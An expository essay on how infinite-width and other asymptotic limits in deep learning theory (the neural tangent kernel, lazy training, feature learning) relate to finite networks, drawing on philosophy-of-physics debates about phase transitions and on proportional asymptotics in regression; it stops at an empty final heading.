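# Idealized asymptotic limits as explanations in deep learning theory

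## Infinite limits and what they are asked to explain

Deep learning theory is the mathematical study of how neural networks learn from data. A large network has billions of adjustable numbers that all affect one another, and nobody can solve its equations directly. Theorists therefore often imagine a sequence of ever larger networks and calculate what their behaviour tends to. The result is called an asymptotic limit, and it is idealized because no real network has infinitely many neurons or learns in infinitely small steps. Papers regularly use these limits to explain the networks that people actually use, and it takes some work to tell which explanations to believe.

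Limits are attractive because neural networks are so complex. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a researcher can record every number in a network at every moment of training and knows the exact rule that updates them. Few sciences have such complete access to what they study. But a researcher cannot work out with pen and paper how hundreds of billions of interacting numbers will behave.

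### A two-layer network and its training

A neural network is a function with adjustable parameters. A small one with two layers of weights fits on a line:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\, \sigma(w_i \cdot x)$$

The input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each hidden neuron multiplies these numbers by its own weights $w_i$, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to the total. A common choice for $\sigma$, the ReLU, turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is a sum of the neurons' values, each multiplied by an output weight $a_i$. The network's width is the number $n$ of neurons in the hidden layer. The factor $1/\sqrt{n}$ keeps the output at a steady size as the width grows, since a sum of $n$ independent random terms centred on zero is typically about $\sqrt{n}$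 in size.

With images of 28 by 28 pixels and a width of 1,000, this network has 785,000 weights. We write $\theta$ for the list of all the weights. The $n$ values $\sigma(w_i \cdot x)$ are the network's hidden representation of the input, also called its features. Deeper networks have several hidden layers, each with its own representation.

Training needs a set of $m$ examples, each an input $x_\alpha$ with a correct answer $y_\alpha$, and a loss that measures how wrong the network is on them. The squared loss is $L = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\alpha (f(x_\alpha) - y_\alpha)^2$. Gradient descent starts from random weights, computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and moves all the weights a short way downhill:

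$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of each step, and training takes many thousands of steps. Theorists usually let $\eta$ go to zero, so that the weights move continuously. This is already a limit, and they call it gradient flow.

A network's training error is its error on the examples it trained on. Its test error, which is what people care about, is its error on fresh examples. A big enough network can fit randomly assigned labels, which contain no pattern to learn, yet the same network still does well on fresh data after training on real labels. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, found this seemingly paradoxical and noted that kernel methods, an older family of techniques, have the same two properties. It is also puzzling that wide networks mostly reach a low training error, because the loss, as a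 function of the weights, is full of saddle points and other irregularities that ought to slow gradient descent down or trap it.

### What a limit states

Let $q_n$ be some property of a network of width $n$, such as its test error averaged over random starting weights. The statement

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} q_n = q$$

means that for any tolerance, however small, there is a width beyond which $q_n$ stays within that tolerance of $q$. Nothing in the definition fixes that width. It might be 100, or it might exceed the number of atoms in the galaxy, and the limit would be the same.

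Theorists often also give a rate of convergence. Writing $q_n - q = O(1/n)$ means that the gap is at most $C/n$ for some constant $C$, once $n$ is large enough. Doubling the width then halves this bound. If the gap is $O(1/\sqrt{n})$, halving the bound requires four times the width. The notation doesn't give the value of $C$, so the rate alone can't tell us how large the gap might be for a particular network.

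The oldest infinite-width result is about untrained networks. With random weights, the two-layer network above is a sum of $n$ independent random functions with the same distribution, so the central limit theorem applies. As the width grows, the outputs at any finite set of inputs approach a joint Gaussian distribution, and the network becomes a Gaussian process. Neal proved this for networks with one hidden layer in the 1990s. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (Halverson, 2026) lists later extensions to deep networks, image networks (where width is the number of channels) and attention networks (where it is the number of attention heads). *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (Bahri, Hanin and colleagues, 2023) starts from this result, then connects trained networks to linear models and kernels, and finally adds back the effects of large but finite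 width.

### Kernel regression and the tangent kernel

Kernel regression needs a kernel, a function $k(x, x')$ that scores how similar two inputs are. Its prediction for a new input is a weighted sum of that input's similarities to the training points:

$$f(x) = \sum_\alpha c_\alpha\, k(x, x_\alpha)$$

The method picks the coefficients $c_\alpha$ so that the formula reproduces the training answers exactly. In matrix form, $c = K^{-1}y$, where $K$ holds the similarities among the training points. Suppose two training points have answers 1 and 0, and each has similarity 1 to itself and 0.5 to the other. The coefficients are then 4/3 and −2/3. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the point labelled 1 and 0.6 to the point labelled 0 gets the prediction 0.8 × 4/3 − 0.6 × 2/3 = 2/3. The data affect only the coefficients. The choice of kernel fixes the measure of similarity beforehand, and more data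 will not change it.

A neural network has a kernel of its own. Suppose it takes one small gradient step on a single example $x'$ with answer $y'$. For the squared loss, the weights change by

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,(y' - f(x'))\, \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

A first-order Taylor expansion then gives the change in the output at any other input $x$. It is approximately $\nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \Delta\theta$, which works out to

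$$\Delta f(x) \approx \eta\,(y' - f(x'))\,\Theta(x, x'), \qquad \Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x')$$

The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the network's parameter gradients at two inputs. It measures how strongly training on $x'$ affects the network's output at $x$. With many training examples, their contributions add up. The formula holds at any width, and its only idealization so far is the small step.

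For the two-layer network the kernel is an average over neurons:

$$\Theta(x,x') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ \sigma(w_i \cdot x)\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x') + a_i^2\, \sigma'(w_i \cdot x)\,\sigma'(w_i \cdot x')\; x \cdot x' \Big]$$

The part with $\sigma$ comes from the output weights and compares the hidden representations of the two inputs. The part with the derivative $\sigma'$ comes from the hidden weights, and for a ReLU it picks out the neurons that are active on both inputs. The formula depends on the current weights, so the kernel generally changes as the network trains. This differs from kernel regression, where the similarities between inputs are fixed.

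They also stay put in a linearized network, which keeps only the first-order Taylor term around the starting weights $\theta_0$:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;\theta) = f(x;\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0)$$

This model is linear in its parameters, though it can still be a very crooked function of $x$. Its gradient is the same at every point of training, so its tangent kernel is fixed at the starting value $\Theta_0$. Under gradient flow its outputs obey a linear differential equation, and after unlimited training they arrive at

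$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + \Theta_0(x, X)\,\Theta_0(X,X)^{-1}\,(Y - f_0(X))$$

where $X$ and $Y$ stand for all the training inputs and answers, and the matrix $\Theta_0(X,X)$ has to be invertible. If the network starts with outputs of zero, this is the kernel regression formula with $\Theta_0$ as the kernel. Otherwise it is kernel regression on whatever the starting network got wrong.

The course of training can be solved too. The training error splits into independent patterns, one for each eigenvector of the kernel matrix, and a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ shrinks as $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. In the two-point example, the eigenvalue is 1.5 for error that the two points share and 0.5 for error in which they differ. At $\eta t = 2$, the shared error has shrunk to 5% of its starting size and the other to 37%. Jacot and colleagues gave this ordering as a theoretical reason to stop training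 early, before the network fits the slow patterns, which may be mostly noise.

A theorem by Jacot and colleagues extends this analysis of linear models to ordinary nonlinear networks. They proved that, with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ factor in each layer, the tangent kernel loses its randomness as the widths go to infinity and then stays constant throughout training. Each weight barely moves, but the small movements of very many weights together change the output. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that, with a learning rate below a certain threshold and a large enough width, the network's path through training stays within $O(1/\sqrt{n})$ of the path of its linearized version. This kind of training is called the kernel regime or lazy training.

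### Four uses of a limit

Theorists may want a limit to predict a number, explain why a phenomenon occurs, guide a design choice, or support a guarantee. People often conflate these goals, although a limit must meet quite different standards for each.

A prediction only needs to be close to the measured value. For linearized networks, theorists can calculate the expected test error on a given task from the kernel and the structure of the input data, and Simon and colleagues show that such calculations agree with experiment. Those predictions would be just as accurate if the agreement were a coincidence, though the agreement might not hold in new cases.

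An infinite limit explains a real network's behavior only if the same cause produces that behavior in both. For example, networks often learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In the kernel limit, this happens because simple patterns tend to have large eigenvalues, so their errors shrink first. Deep linear networks, which drop the nonlinear function $\sigma$ but keep several layers of weights, provide another explanation. Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that these networks learn the strongest input–output correlations first, one after another, with dynamics that are far from linear in the weights. Both idealized models reproduce the observation, but through different mechanisms, so seeing a real network learn simple patterns first does not establish which model, if either, describes it.

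A theory can give useful guidance with much less than a full solution. Simon and colleagues compare such guidance to the Reynolds number in fluid mechanics, which engineers use to predict whether flow in a pipe will be turbulent without solving for the flow. Their examples from deep learning include a rule of thumb about batch size, the number of examples the network uses for each step. Doubling the batch size and the learning rate while halving the number of steps keeps training on nearly the same path. Theorists recovered this rule by treating training as an approximation to a continuous random process. The same reasoning gave a different rule for adaptive optimizers, which adjust the step size for each weight. For these, the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size. Neither rule helps decide what the batch size should be.

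A guarantee is the most literal of the four. Jacot and colleagues showed that training reaches the lowest possible loss in the infinite-width limit, provided the loss is convex in the network's outputs and the limiting kernel is positive definite (roughly, no pattern of errors has eigenvalue zero). They proved positive definiteness for inputs on a sphere and networks with at least one hidden layer and a non-polynomial $\sigma$. Their proof that the kernel stays constant also assumes a smoother $\sigma$ than the ReLU, although they doubted that the assumption was strictly necessary. A prediction can still be accurate when such conditions are slightly violated, but a guarantee no longer applies, and this one covers only infinitely wide networks. *Position* (2026), an essay on what should count as evidence in machine learning research, argues more generally that idealized theory supplies precise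 definitions and proofs but often leaves the observable consequences for finite systems implicit, and that its validity outside its assumptions is unknown until somebody tests it.

A limit can serve one of these purposes well and another badly, as the kernel limit shows. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, credit it with exact training dynamics and provable convergence, but call it conceptually limited because a fixed kernel cannot capture how practical networks reorganize their representations. Simon and colleagues add that linearized models often overestimate how much data a real network needs, but also cite evidence that the fine-tuning of language models comes close to the linearized regime.

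### The gas and the frozen network

The ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, is the usual reason for trusting infinite limits. Physicists derive it for infinitely many particles, but it also works for the finite number in a real container. A litre of air at freezing point and normal pressure holds about 2.7 × 10²² molecules. With that many molecules, random fluctuations in the total energy are smaller than one part in a hundred billion, which no pressure gauge can detect.

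In the infinite-width limit of the two-layer network with its factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$, the hidden representations never change during training. The network fits the training data using the features it had at random initialization, so there is no feature learning, which is the change in representations during training that affects what a network learns. Halverson presents the mathematics with evident admiration but then remarks, "This cannot be the crux of deep learning." Widening the network doesn't help, because under this scaling a wider network is closer to the limit.

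We cannot tell whether a limit is like the gas or like the frozen network by noting that infinity is unrealistic. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook that borrows its methods from physics, raises two objections to infinite width. The limit is unphysical, because nobody can program a function with infinitely many components, and it is a poor model of deep networks, because it loses representation learning. The first objection applies equally to an infinite number of gas molecules, and nobody holds that against the gas law. The second is the one that matters, but it is about one particular limit. If the output factor shrinks as $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt{n}$, with the learning rate adjusted to match, the infinite-width limit is still well defined and the features do change.

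Many theorists believe that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to some model of infinite size, much as the grid in a computer simulation approximates a smooth flow of air. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. They concede that nobody has made it precise or proved it, and they say that a general benefit from finite size that cannot be obtained any other way would refute it. Even if the hypothesis is true, it leaves open which infinite model a practical network approximates, and the network learns features under only one of the two scalings just described.

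## Telling a limiting value from an infinite system

People use the phrase "in the infinite-width limit" to mean either the value that some property approaches as finite networks get wider, or an infinitely wide network with properties of its own. The limiting value usually matches the infinite network's value. When it doesn't, a correct theorem about the infinite network can be misleading about wide finite ones, so it makes sense to determine which meaning a paper uses before asking how realistic its limit is.

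### Three shapes that keep growing

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, worked out this difference for physics. In his terms, an approximation is an inexact description of the system one cares about. An idealization is a separate system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the system one cares about. Take a body of unit mass that falls from rest through thin air. Its speed is

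$$v(t) = \frac{g}{c}\left(1 - e^{-ct}\right) = gt - \tfrac{1}{2}gct^2 + \dots$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity and $c$ measures the air resistance. Early in the fall, $v = gt$ is a good approximation. Someone who goes on to imagine a body falling in a vacuum, where $v = gt$ holds exactly, has moved from an approximation to an idealization.

That move is harmless here, but it can fail. A colony of bacteria that doubles at regular intervals grows roughly exponentially. The exponential law is slightly wrong because bacteria come in whole numbers, and it becomes more accurate as the colony grows. But an infinite colony is not a perfect instance of the law, because the formula then reduces to infinity equals infinity.

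Norton's clearest examples are the ratios of surface area to volume of three growing shapes. The capsule is a cylinder of radius 1 and length $a$ with a hemisphere on each end. The sphere has radius $r$. The ellipsoid is a sphere of radius 1 stretched along one axis until its half-length is $a$. "Size" in the table means $a$ or $r$.

| Shape | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Limit of the ratio | Ratio of the infinite shape |
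|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule | 2.12 | 2.01 | 2 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |
| Sphere | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 | there is no infinite sphere |
| Ellipsoid | 2.37 | 2.36 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.36 | 2 (infinite cylinder) |

The capsule has area $2\pi a + 4\pi$ and volume $\pi a + 4\pi/3$. As it lengthens, the end caps matter less, and the ratio of area to volume tends to 2. The infinite cylinder also has a ratio of 2. (Its area and volume are both infinite, so Norton defines its ratio by cutting out a finite piece and letting the piece grow.) In Norton's terms, the limit property (the value the ratio tends to) matches the limit system (the infinite shape).

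A sphere's ratio of surface area to volume is $3/r$, which tends to 0 as the radius $r$ grows. But no sphere has an infinite radius, because a sphere is the set of points at a fixed distance from a centre, and no two points in space are infinitely far apart. So there is a limit property but no limit system that has it. The limit property is still usable, since very large spheres have very little surface for their volume.

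For the ellipsoid, the limiting ratio differs from the ratio of the limit system. The ellipsoid's volume is $4\pi a/3$ and its area approaches $\pi^2 a$, so its ratio of area to volume tends to $3\pi/4$. Its limit system is the infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The two differ because an ellipsoid tapers along its whole length. Halfway from the centre to the tip, its radius is 0.87 however long it is. As the ellipsoid lengthens, that halfway point moves off to infinity, so the infinite shape has no taper. Anyone who used the cylinder to estimate the ratio for long ellipsoids would be wrong by about 15%, and choosing longer ellipsoids would not help.

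Similar failures occur in physics. Physicists derive the Boltzmann equation, which describes a dilute gas, from $n$ hard spheres of diameter $d$, letting $n$ grow and $d$ shrink so that $nd^2$ stays fixed. In the infinite system, the spheres are points. After two points collide, there are six unknown velocity components but only four equations to determine them, three from conservation of momentum and one from conservation of energy. The plane of contact between spheres of positive diameter supplies the missing information, but points have no such plane. The limit therefore yields a good equation even though the infinite system doesn't contain enough information to calculate the outcome of a collision.

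An infinite system can also do things that no finite one does. Norton considers a chain of masses joined by springs. A finite chain at rest stays at rest, but an infinite chain obeying the same equations can start moving by itself, violating both determinism and the conservation of energy. This is possible because each mass takes its motion from the next one along, and there is no last mass where this would fail. Physicists exclude such solutions by adding conditions, such as a bound on how far the masses move. Norton seems right that when the infinite system conflicts with the finite ones, physicists correct the infinite one.

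### Why boiling water is a puzzle

A phase transition is an abrupt change in the bulk properties of matter, such as boiling or iron's loss of permanent magnetism above 1043 kelvin. Physicists have two theories of these changes. Thermodynamics uses only bulk quantities such as temperature and volume, while statistical mechanics derives those quantities from the behaviour of the particles.

In thermodynamics, the mark of a transition is a singularity in the free energy, a quantity equal to the energy minus temperature times entropy. Its derivatives give properties such as magnetization, and at a singularity some derivative jumps or becomes infinite. In statistical mechanics the free energy is

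$$F = -kT \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_s e^{-E_s/kT}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, $k$ is Boltzmann's constant, and the sum runs over all states $s$ of the system, with energies $E_s$. Each term is a smooth function (strictly, an analytic one). A sum of finitely many such terms is smooth too, and so is its logarithm, because $Z$ is positive. It seems to follow that a finite collection of particles has no phase transitions.

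The standard solution is the thermodynamic limit, in which the number of particles and the volume both go to infinity at a fixed density. This works because the limit of a sequence of smooth functions can have a kink. In 1944 Lars Onsager used this limit to derive a phase transition for the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of spins that each point up or down and tend to agree with their neighbours. Until then physicists had been unsure whether they needed infinite systems. Butterfield and Bouatta (2011), in *Emergence and Reduction Combined in Phase Transitions*, mention a 1937 meeting at which Hendrik Kramers put the question to a vote.

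The physicist Leo Kadanoff later stated outright that the existence of a phase transition "requires an infinite system". But water boils in a kettle, which holds a finite number of molecules. Norton, in *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence in the Physics of Phase Transitions*, calls this wording dangerous because anyone who took it literally would have to conclude that boiling water refutes the atomic theory of matter.

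### A magnet on the way to the limit

A toy magnet makes the problem easier to see. Suppose that $N$ tiny magnetic moments, each of strength $\mu$, lock together so that all of them point up or all of them point down. In a magnetic field $h$, the two states have energies $-N\mu h$ and $+N\mu h$, so the sum over states has only two terms:

$$Z = e^{N\mu h/kT} + e^{-N\mu h/kT}$$

The average magnetization, as a fraction of its maximum, is the probability of "up" minus the probability of "down":

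$$m = \frac{e^{N\mu h/kT} - e^{-N\mu h/kT}}{e^{N\mu h/kT} + e^{-N\mu h/kT}} = \tanh\left(\frac{N\mu h}{kT}\right)$$

In a weak field with $\mu h/kT = 0.001$, the magnetization is about 0.1 with 100 moments, 0.76 with 1,000, and within a few parts in a billion of 1 with 10,000. For any finite $N$, the magnetization rises smoothly from near −1 to near 1 as the field passes from negative to positive. Its slope at $h = 0$ is $N\mu/kT$, so the rise gets steeper in proportion to $N$ and becomes a jump only in the limit $N \to \infty$.

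A lump of metal might have 10²² such moments. If each is as strong as a single electron's and the lump is at room temperature, nearly the whole rise happens as the field changes by a few millionths of a billionth of the Earth's magnetic field, so no laboratory could tell it from a jump.

The toy magnet also shows how a limiting value can differ from a property of an infinite system. At zero field, $m = 0$ for every finite $N$, so its limit as $N$ goes to infinity is 0. If $N$ goes to infinity first and the field then goes to zero, $m$ tends to 1 from above and −1 from below. An infinite magnet at zero field can be in either state, and the finite averages don't determine which.

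The example assumes that the moments align. In a real magnet, interactions between the moments align them, and this alignment stops above the critical temperature. But Menon and Callender, in *Turn and Face The Strange … Ch-Ch-Changes*, describe the same steepening in the Ising model, where the interactions produce the alignment.

### Whether the explanation needs infinity

In *Infinite Idealizations in Science*, Fletcher, Palacios and colleagues describe a debate among philosophers between "essentialists", who think science cannot account for some phenomena without idealizations, and "dispensabilists", who think a mature theory can do without them.

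Robert Batterman has made the best-known case for the essentialists. In *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, Batterman (2004) accepts that real systems are finite but holds that understanding them requires infinite ones "in a very strong sense", a proposal he himself calls outlandish. He starts by distinguishing regular from singular limits. In a regular limit, the finite behaviour smoothly approaches the infinite behaviour, as special relativity approaches Newtonian mechanics when speeds become small compared with that of light. In a singular limit, the behaviour at the limit differs in kind from the behaviour leading up to it, and Batterman thinks it makes no sense to say that a smooth finite function approximates the singularity. He also regards the differences between phases as physical discontinuities, like a drop breaking off from a dripping tap. If so, a description that used only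 smooth functions would omit a real feature of the system.

Batterman was replying to Craig Callender, who had argued in 2001 that this takes thermodynamics too seriously. In his view, physicists represent a transition by a singularity because that is convenient at the macroscopic scale, and it doesn't follow that a statistical mechanical description of the particles must contain one. Menon and Callender also examine how a vapour condenses. Past the condensation point, random fluctuations produce small droplets. Most of them shrink again, because forming a small droplet's surface takes more energy than forming its interior releases. Once a droplet exceeds a critical size, it grows until the liquid has taken over. Simulations of finite Ising models show the corresponding process in a magnet. This evidence suggests that the apparent jump is a fast process with intermediate stages that finite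 statistical mechanics can describe.

In *Less is Different*, Butterfield (2011) responds to the point about singular limits. He agrees with Batterman that taking $N$ to infinity lets physicists deduce strikingly new behaviour. But he argues that a weaker, still vivid version of that behaviour already appears at finite $N$, and that only this version is physically real. The infinite limit is then justified on ordinary grounds, because it makes the mathematics easier and gives results as accurate as anyone needs.

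Butterfield thinks the limit looks mysterious because people have been watching the wrong quantity. The toy magnet's magnetization does not jump at zero field with 100 moments, or even with 10²², but it does in the limit. The absence of a jump at every finite size gives no hint of this. The slope of the magnetization does, because it grows in proportion to $N$ and so tends to infinity. Menon and Callender likewise argue that behind the yes-or-no property that appears only at infinity there is a graded quantity that approaches its limit in a well-defined way. The argument from singular limits seems hard to defend in light of this. Butterfield notes that Batterman himself later called his talk of genuine physical singularities sloppy.

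Norton goes further than Butterfield and argues that the calculations never use an infinite system. Physicists follow a property through a sequence of finite systems and take its limit, which gives them a good approximation. An infinite system adds nothing if its property matches that limit, and is misleading if it doesn't. Norton applies this argument even to the renormalization group, a method that repeatedly averages over small-scale detail and that Batterman thinks does need an infinite system.

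The claim that a matching infinite system adds nothing may be too strong. Fletcher and colleagues summarize an essay by Michael Strevens on population genetics, where biologists often assume an infinite population to leave out genetic drift, or chance changes in gene frequencies. Strevens argues that the infinite model explains better than the finite model behind it. That is plausible when drift makes no difference to the outcome, since a model without drift makes it obvious that something else is responsible. Batterman (2008), in *Idealization and modeling*, makes a comparable claim about breaking drops. He compares the theory of continuous fluids with simulations of individual molecules and argues that the simulations cannot provide a full understanding by themselves. But these are claims about how people come to understand something, so they could be true even though no infinite population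 or perfectly continuous fluid exists and the effect is present in finite systems.

### Transitions in systems that stay finite

Some abrupt changes happen in systems that have no usable thermodynamic limit. Menon and Callender mention small clusters of sodium atoms, which go from solid-like to liquid-like, and systems held together by gravity. Physicists have therefore proposed definitions of a phase transition that work at finite $N$. One definition is based on how the temperature of an isolated system changes as the system gains energy. The temperature normally rises, but at some transitions it falls before rising again, and this dip marks the transition.

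Mainwood proposed in 2006 that a finite system has a phase transition wherever its infinite counterpart has a singularity. This definition keeps the usual mathematics, but Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021) point out in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite* that it would give four spins in a square a phase transition at Onsager's critical temperature. They also object that the definition starts from the infinite system, whose behavior physicists often don't know and estimate from finite systems of increasing size.

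Lavis and colleagues build their proposal on that practice. In a finite magnet, the response to a small field has a high but finite peak near the critical temperature. They call this peak an incipient singularity if it grows without bound as the system gets larger. Theory also predicts how the peak shifts and sharpens. The range of temperatures over which a finite system differs noticeably from an infinite one shrinks as $L^{-1/\nu}$, where $L$ is the number of atoms along one side and $\nu$ is an exponent, about 0.63 for the three-dimensional Ising model. Ignoring constant factors, this range is about 1% of the critical temperature for a simulated cube with 20 spins along each side, and about one part in a trillion for a block of 10²³ atoms. This explains why these finite-size effects are prominent in simulations and why experimenters have seen them only in special cases such as very thin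 films.

Lavis and colleagues stress that nobody can identify an incipient singularity from a single system. Identifying one requires comparing the system's peak with the peaks of larger and smaller systems.

Wreszinski (2026) still defends the essentialist side. *Dynamics of states of infinite quantum systems as a cornerstone* argues that the second law of thermodynamics, by which the entropy of an isolated system rises to a maximum, requires the states of infinite systems. In an isolated finite quantum system, the standard measure of entropy stays exactly constant and the system never settles permanently. Certain infinite chains of spins do settle, and their entropy per spin increases. But if the forces in a finite chain are short-range, disturbances spread at a limited speed, so measurements near the middle of a long chain stay very close to those on an infinite chain until the influence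 of the ends arrives, which takes longer in longer chains. An observer in the middle of a long enough chain can therefore watch it approach equilibrium, although the entropy of the whole chain doesn't rise.

### Earman's principle and the test for networks

In 2004 the philosopher John Earman proposed that an effect does not count as a genuine physical effect if it disappears when one removes the idealization. The spontaneous motion of the infinite spring chain fails this test, because no finite chain moves spontaneously. The magnet passes if one describes the effect as a very steep rise, but fails if one describes it as a perfectly sharp jump. Using the rule to declare boiling unreal would confuse boiling with the singularity that physicists use to represent it.

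Earman's rule identifies effects that a limit adds, but not those it removes. In a cube of 1,000 atoms, 488 are on the surface, and they strongly affect how the cube behaves. In the thermodynamic limit, the share of atoms on the surface is zero. Every effect in the limit might therefore pass the rule even though the limit leaves out much of what matters in a small cluster.

Both problems arise with neural networks. An infinitely wide network is hard to write down, because each neuron's contribution in the two-layer formula carries a factor of $1/\sqrt{n}$ and would be exactly zero if $n$ were infinite. The limit of the sequence is a Gaussian process before training and kernel regression after it. Both are well-defined mathematical objects, but neither contains individual neurons.

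The claim that the tangent kernel stays constant during training resembles the claim that the magnetization jumps. The kernel claim is generally false at finite width $n$, and it is more useful to ask how far the kernel moves. Lee and colleagues bounded the gap between a network's training path and that of its linearized version by a multiple of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the gap itself shrinks at that rate, widening the network from 100 neurons to 10,000 makes it ten times smaller, which an experimenter can check. The guarantee that training reaches the lowest possible loss also has a graded counterpart, the fraction of random starts from which training gets below a chosen loss.

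So the test for a wide-network theorem is whether the behaviour it describes appears at widths people can build and becomes clearer as width increases. An experimenter might train networks of width 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 on the same data, using the theorem's scaling of weights and learning rates, and repeat each run from several random starts. One width is not enough, for the reason Lavis and colleagues give about magnets. In a single network, the kernel might barely change only because the task is easy or the training run is short.

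The restriction to buildable widths matters too. Butterfield notes that his physical examples become unrealistic long before infinity. A gas with enough molecules would reach cosmic size, and gravity would spoil the model. He accepts this because the interesting behaviour appears at much smaller $N$. Networks reach practical limits at smaller sizes. A layer that connects $n$ neurons to $n$ others has $n^2$ weights, so a width of one million gives each such layer a trillion weights. If a theorem's effect appears only beyond that width, the theorem may be true and still describe no network anyone is likely to train.

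Some behaviour, such as feature learning with the $1/\sqrt{n}$ factor, fades as the width grows. A steady decline across the four widths would support the theorem that feature learning vanishes in the limit, but the network with 128 neurons may still depend on it, much as the properties of a small cluster of atoms depend on its surface.

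## Choosing what stays fixed as the problem grows

An experimenter who trains networks of four widths on the same data has chosen to increase the width while keeping the data set fixed. They could also reasonably have enlarged both. Statisticians faced the same choice in regression, where they only had to decide whether the number of parameters $p$ and the number of data points $N$ should each grow or stay fixed. One case of regression can be solved exactly at every size, so we can check the limits against the exact answer.

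### One regression in three sequences

Suppose that an answer $y$ is a weighted sum of $p$ inputs plus noise, $y = \beta \cdot x + \varepsilon$. The inputs are independent standard Gaussian variables, and the noise is Gaussian with variance 1. Least squares estimates the weights $\beta$ by minimizing the squared error on the $N$ data points. Even someone who knew $\beta$ would have an average squared error of 1 on fresh data, because of the noise. The excess prediction error is whatever least squares adds to that, and its average is exactly

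$$\frac{p}{N-p-1} \qquad \text{for } p \le N-2.$$

In *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and Xu credit this calculation to Breiman and Freedman, who published it in 1983.

With 200 data points and 100 parameters, the excess error is 1.01. To approximate that number by a limit, we have to imagine larger problems, and there are many ways to make the problem larger, including the following three.

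| What stays fixed | N = 200 | N = 2,000 | N = 20,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 100 | 1.01 | 0.053 | 0.005 | 0 |
| p/N = 1/2 | 1.01 | 1.001 | 1.0001 | 1 |
| N − p = 100 | 1.01 | 19.2 | 201 | infinite |

All three rows start from the same problem, and their limits are all correct. The 200 data points don't determine which row they belong to.

Classical statistics uses the top row, where the excess error tends to zero. Zero is not a useful estimate, so the classical approximation is the rate at which the error approaches zero, $p/N$. The middle row is an example of proportional asymptotics, in which $p$ and $N$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\gamma = p/N$. The excess error then tends to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. For 200 data points, the approximations compare as follows.

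| Parameters | Exact | Proportional limit | Classical p/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 180 | 9.47 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 198 | 198 | 99 | 0.99 |

With 180 parameters, the classical formula is too small by a factor of ten, while the proportional formula is off by 5%. The proportional formula also nearly matches the classical one when there are few parameters, because the classical formula is the first term of the series $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$. But the proportional formula fails when $p$ is almost as large as $N$. At 199 parameters, it gives 199, while the exact average is infinite.

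Classical statistics doesn't require using $p/N$ here. Standard software works from the actual inputs and corrects for the number of parameters. Lei, Bickel and El Karoui (2016) note in *Asymptotics For High Dimensional Regression M-Estimates* that such corrections solve most of the problems in least squares but don't carry over to regression methods in general.

### Where the extra error comes from

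The sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma = X^\top X/N$, where the rows of $X$ are the $N$ input vectors, records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The true covariance matrix is the identity, so all its eigenvalues are 1. The sample eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_p$ differ from 1 by chance. For a given set of inputs, the excess error averaged over the noise is

$$\frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\hat\Sigma^{-1} = \frac{p}{N} \times \left(\text{average of } \frac{1}{\lambda_i}\right).$$

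If every eigenvalue were 1, this would be the classical $p/N$. With $p$ fixed, the eigenvalues do approach 1 as data accumulate. With $p/N$ fixed, they never do. Marchenko and Pastur proved in 1967 that they settle into a fixed spread between $(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2$ and $(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$, with density

$$\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda},$$

where $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ are the two edges. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the eigenvalues run from 0.086 to 2.91, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ from 0.0026 to 3.80.

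A small eigenvalue corresponds to a direction in which the sampled inputs hardly vary. The data give little information about the weights in that direction, so noise causes large errors in their estimates. The large eigenvalues don't compensate, since the average of $1/\lambda$ over the Marchenko–Pastur density is $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$. More data at the same ratio doesn't help either, because the number of parameters grows in proportion to the data.

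A similar argument gives the exact formula. Least squares estimates the weight on one input from the part of that input that the other $p-1$ inputs cannot reproduce. With 200 data points and 180 inputs, that part lies in a space of $200 - 179 = 21$ dimensions. Its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with 21 degrees of freedom, so the reciprocal of the squared length averages 1/19. Summing this average over the 180 inputs gives $180/19 \approx 9.47$.

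### From Huber's warning to logistic regression

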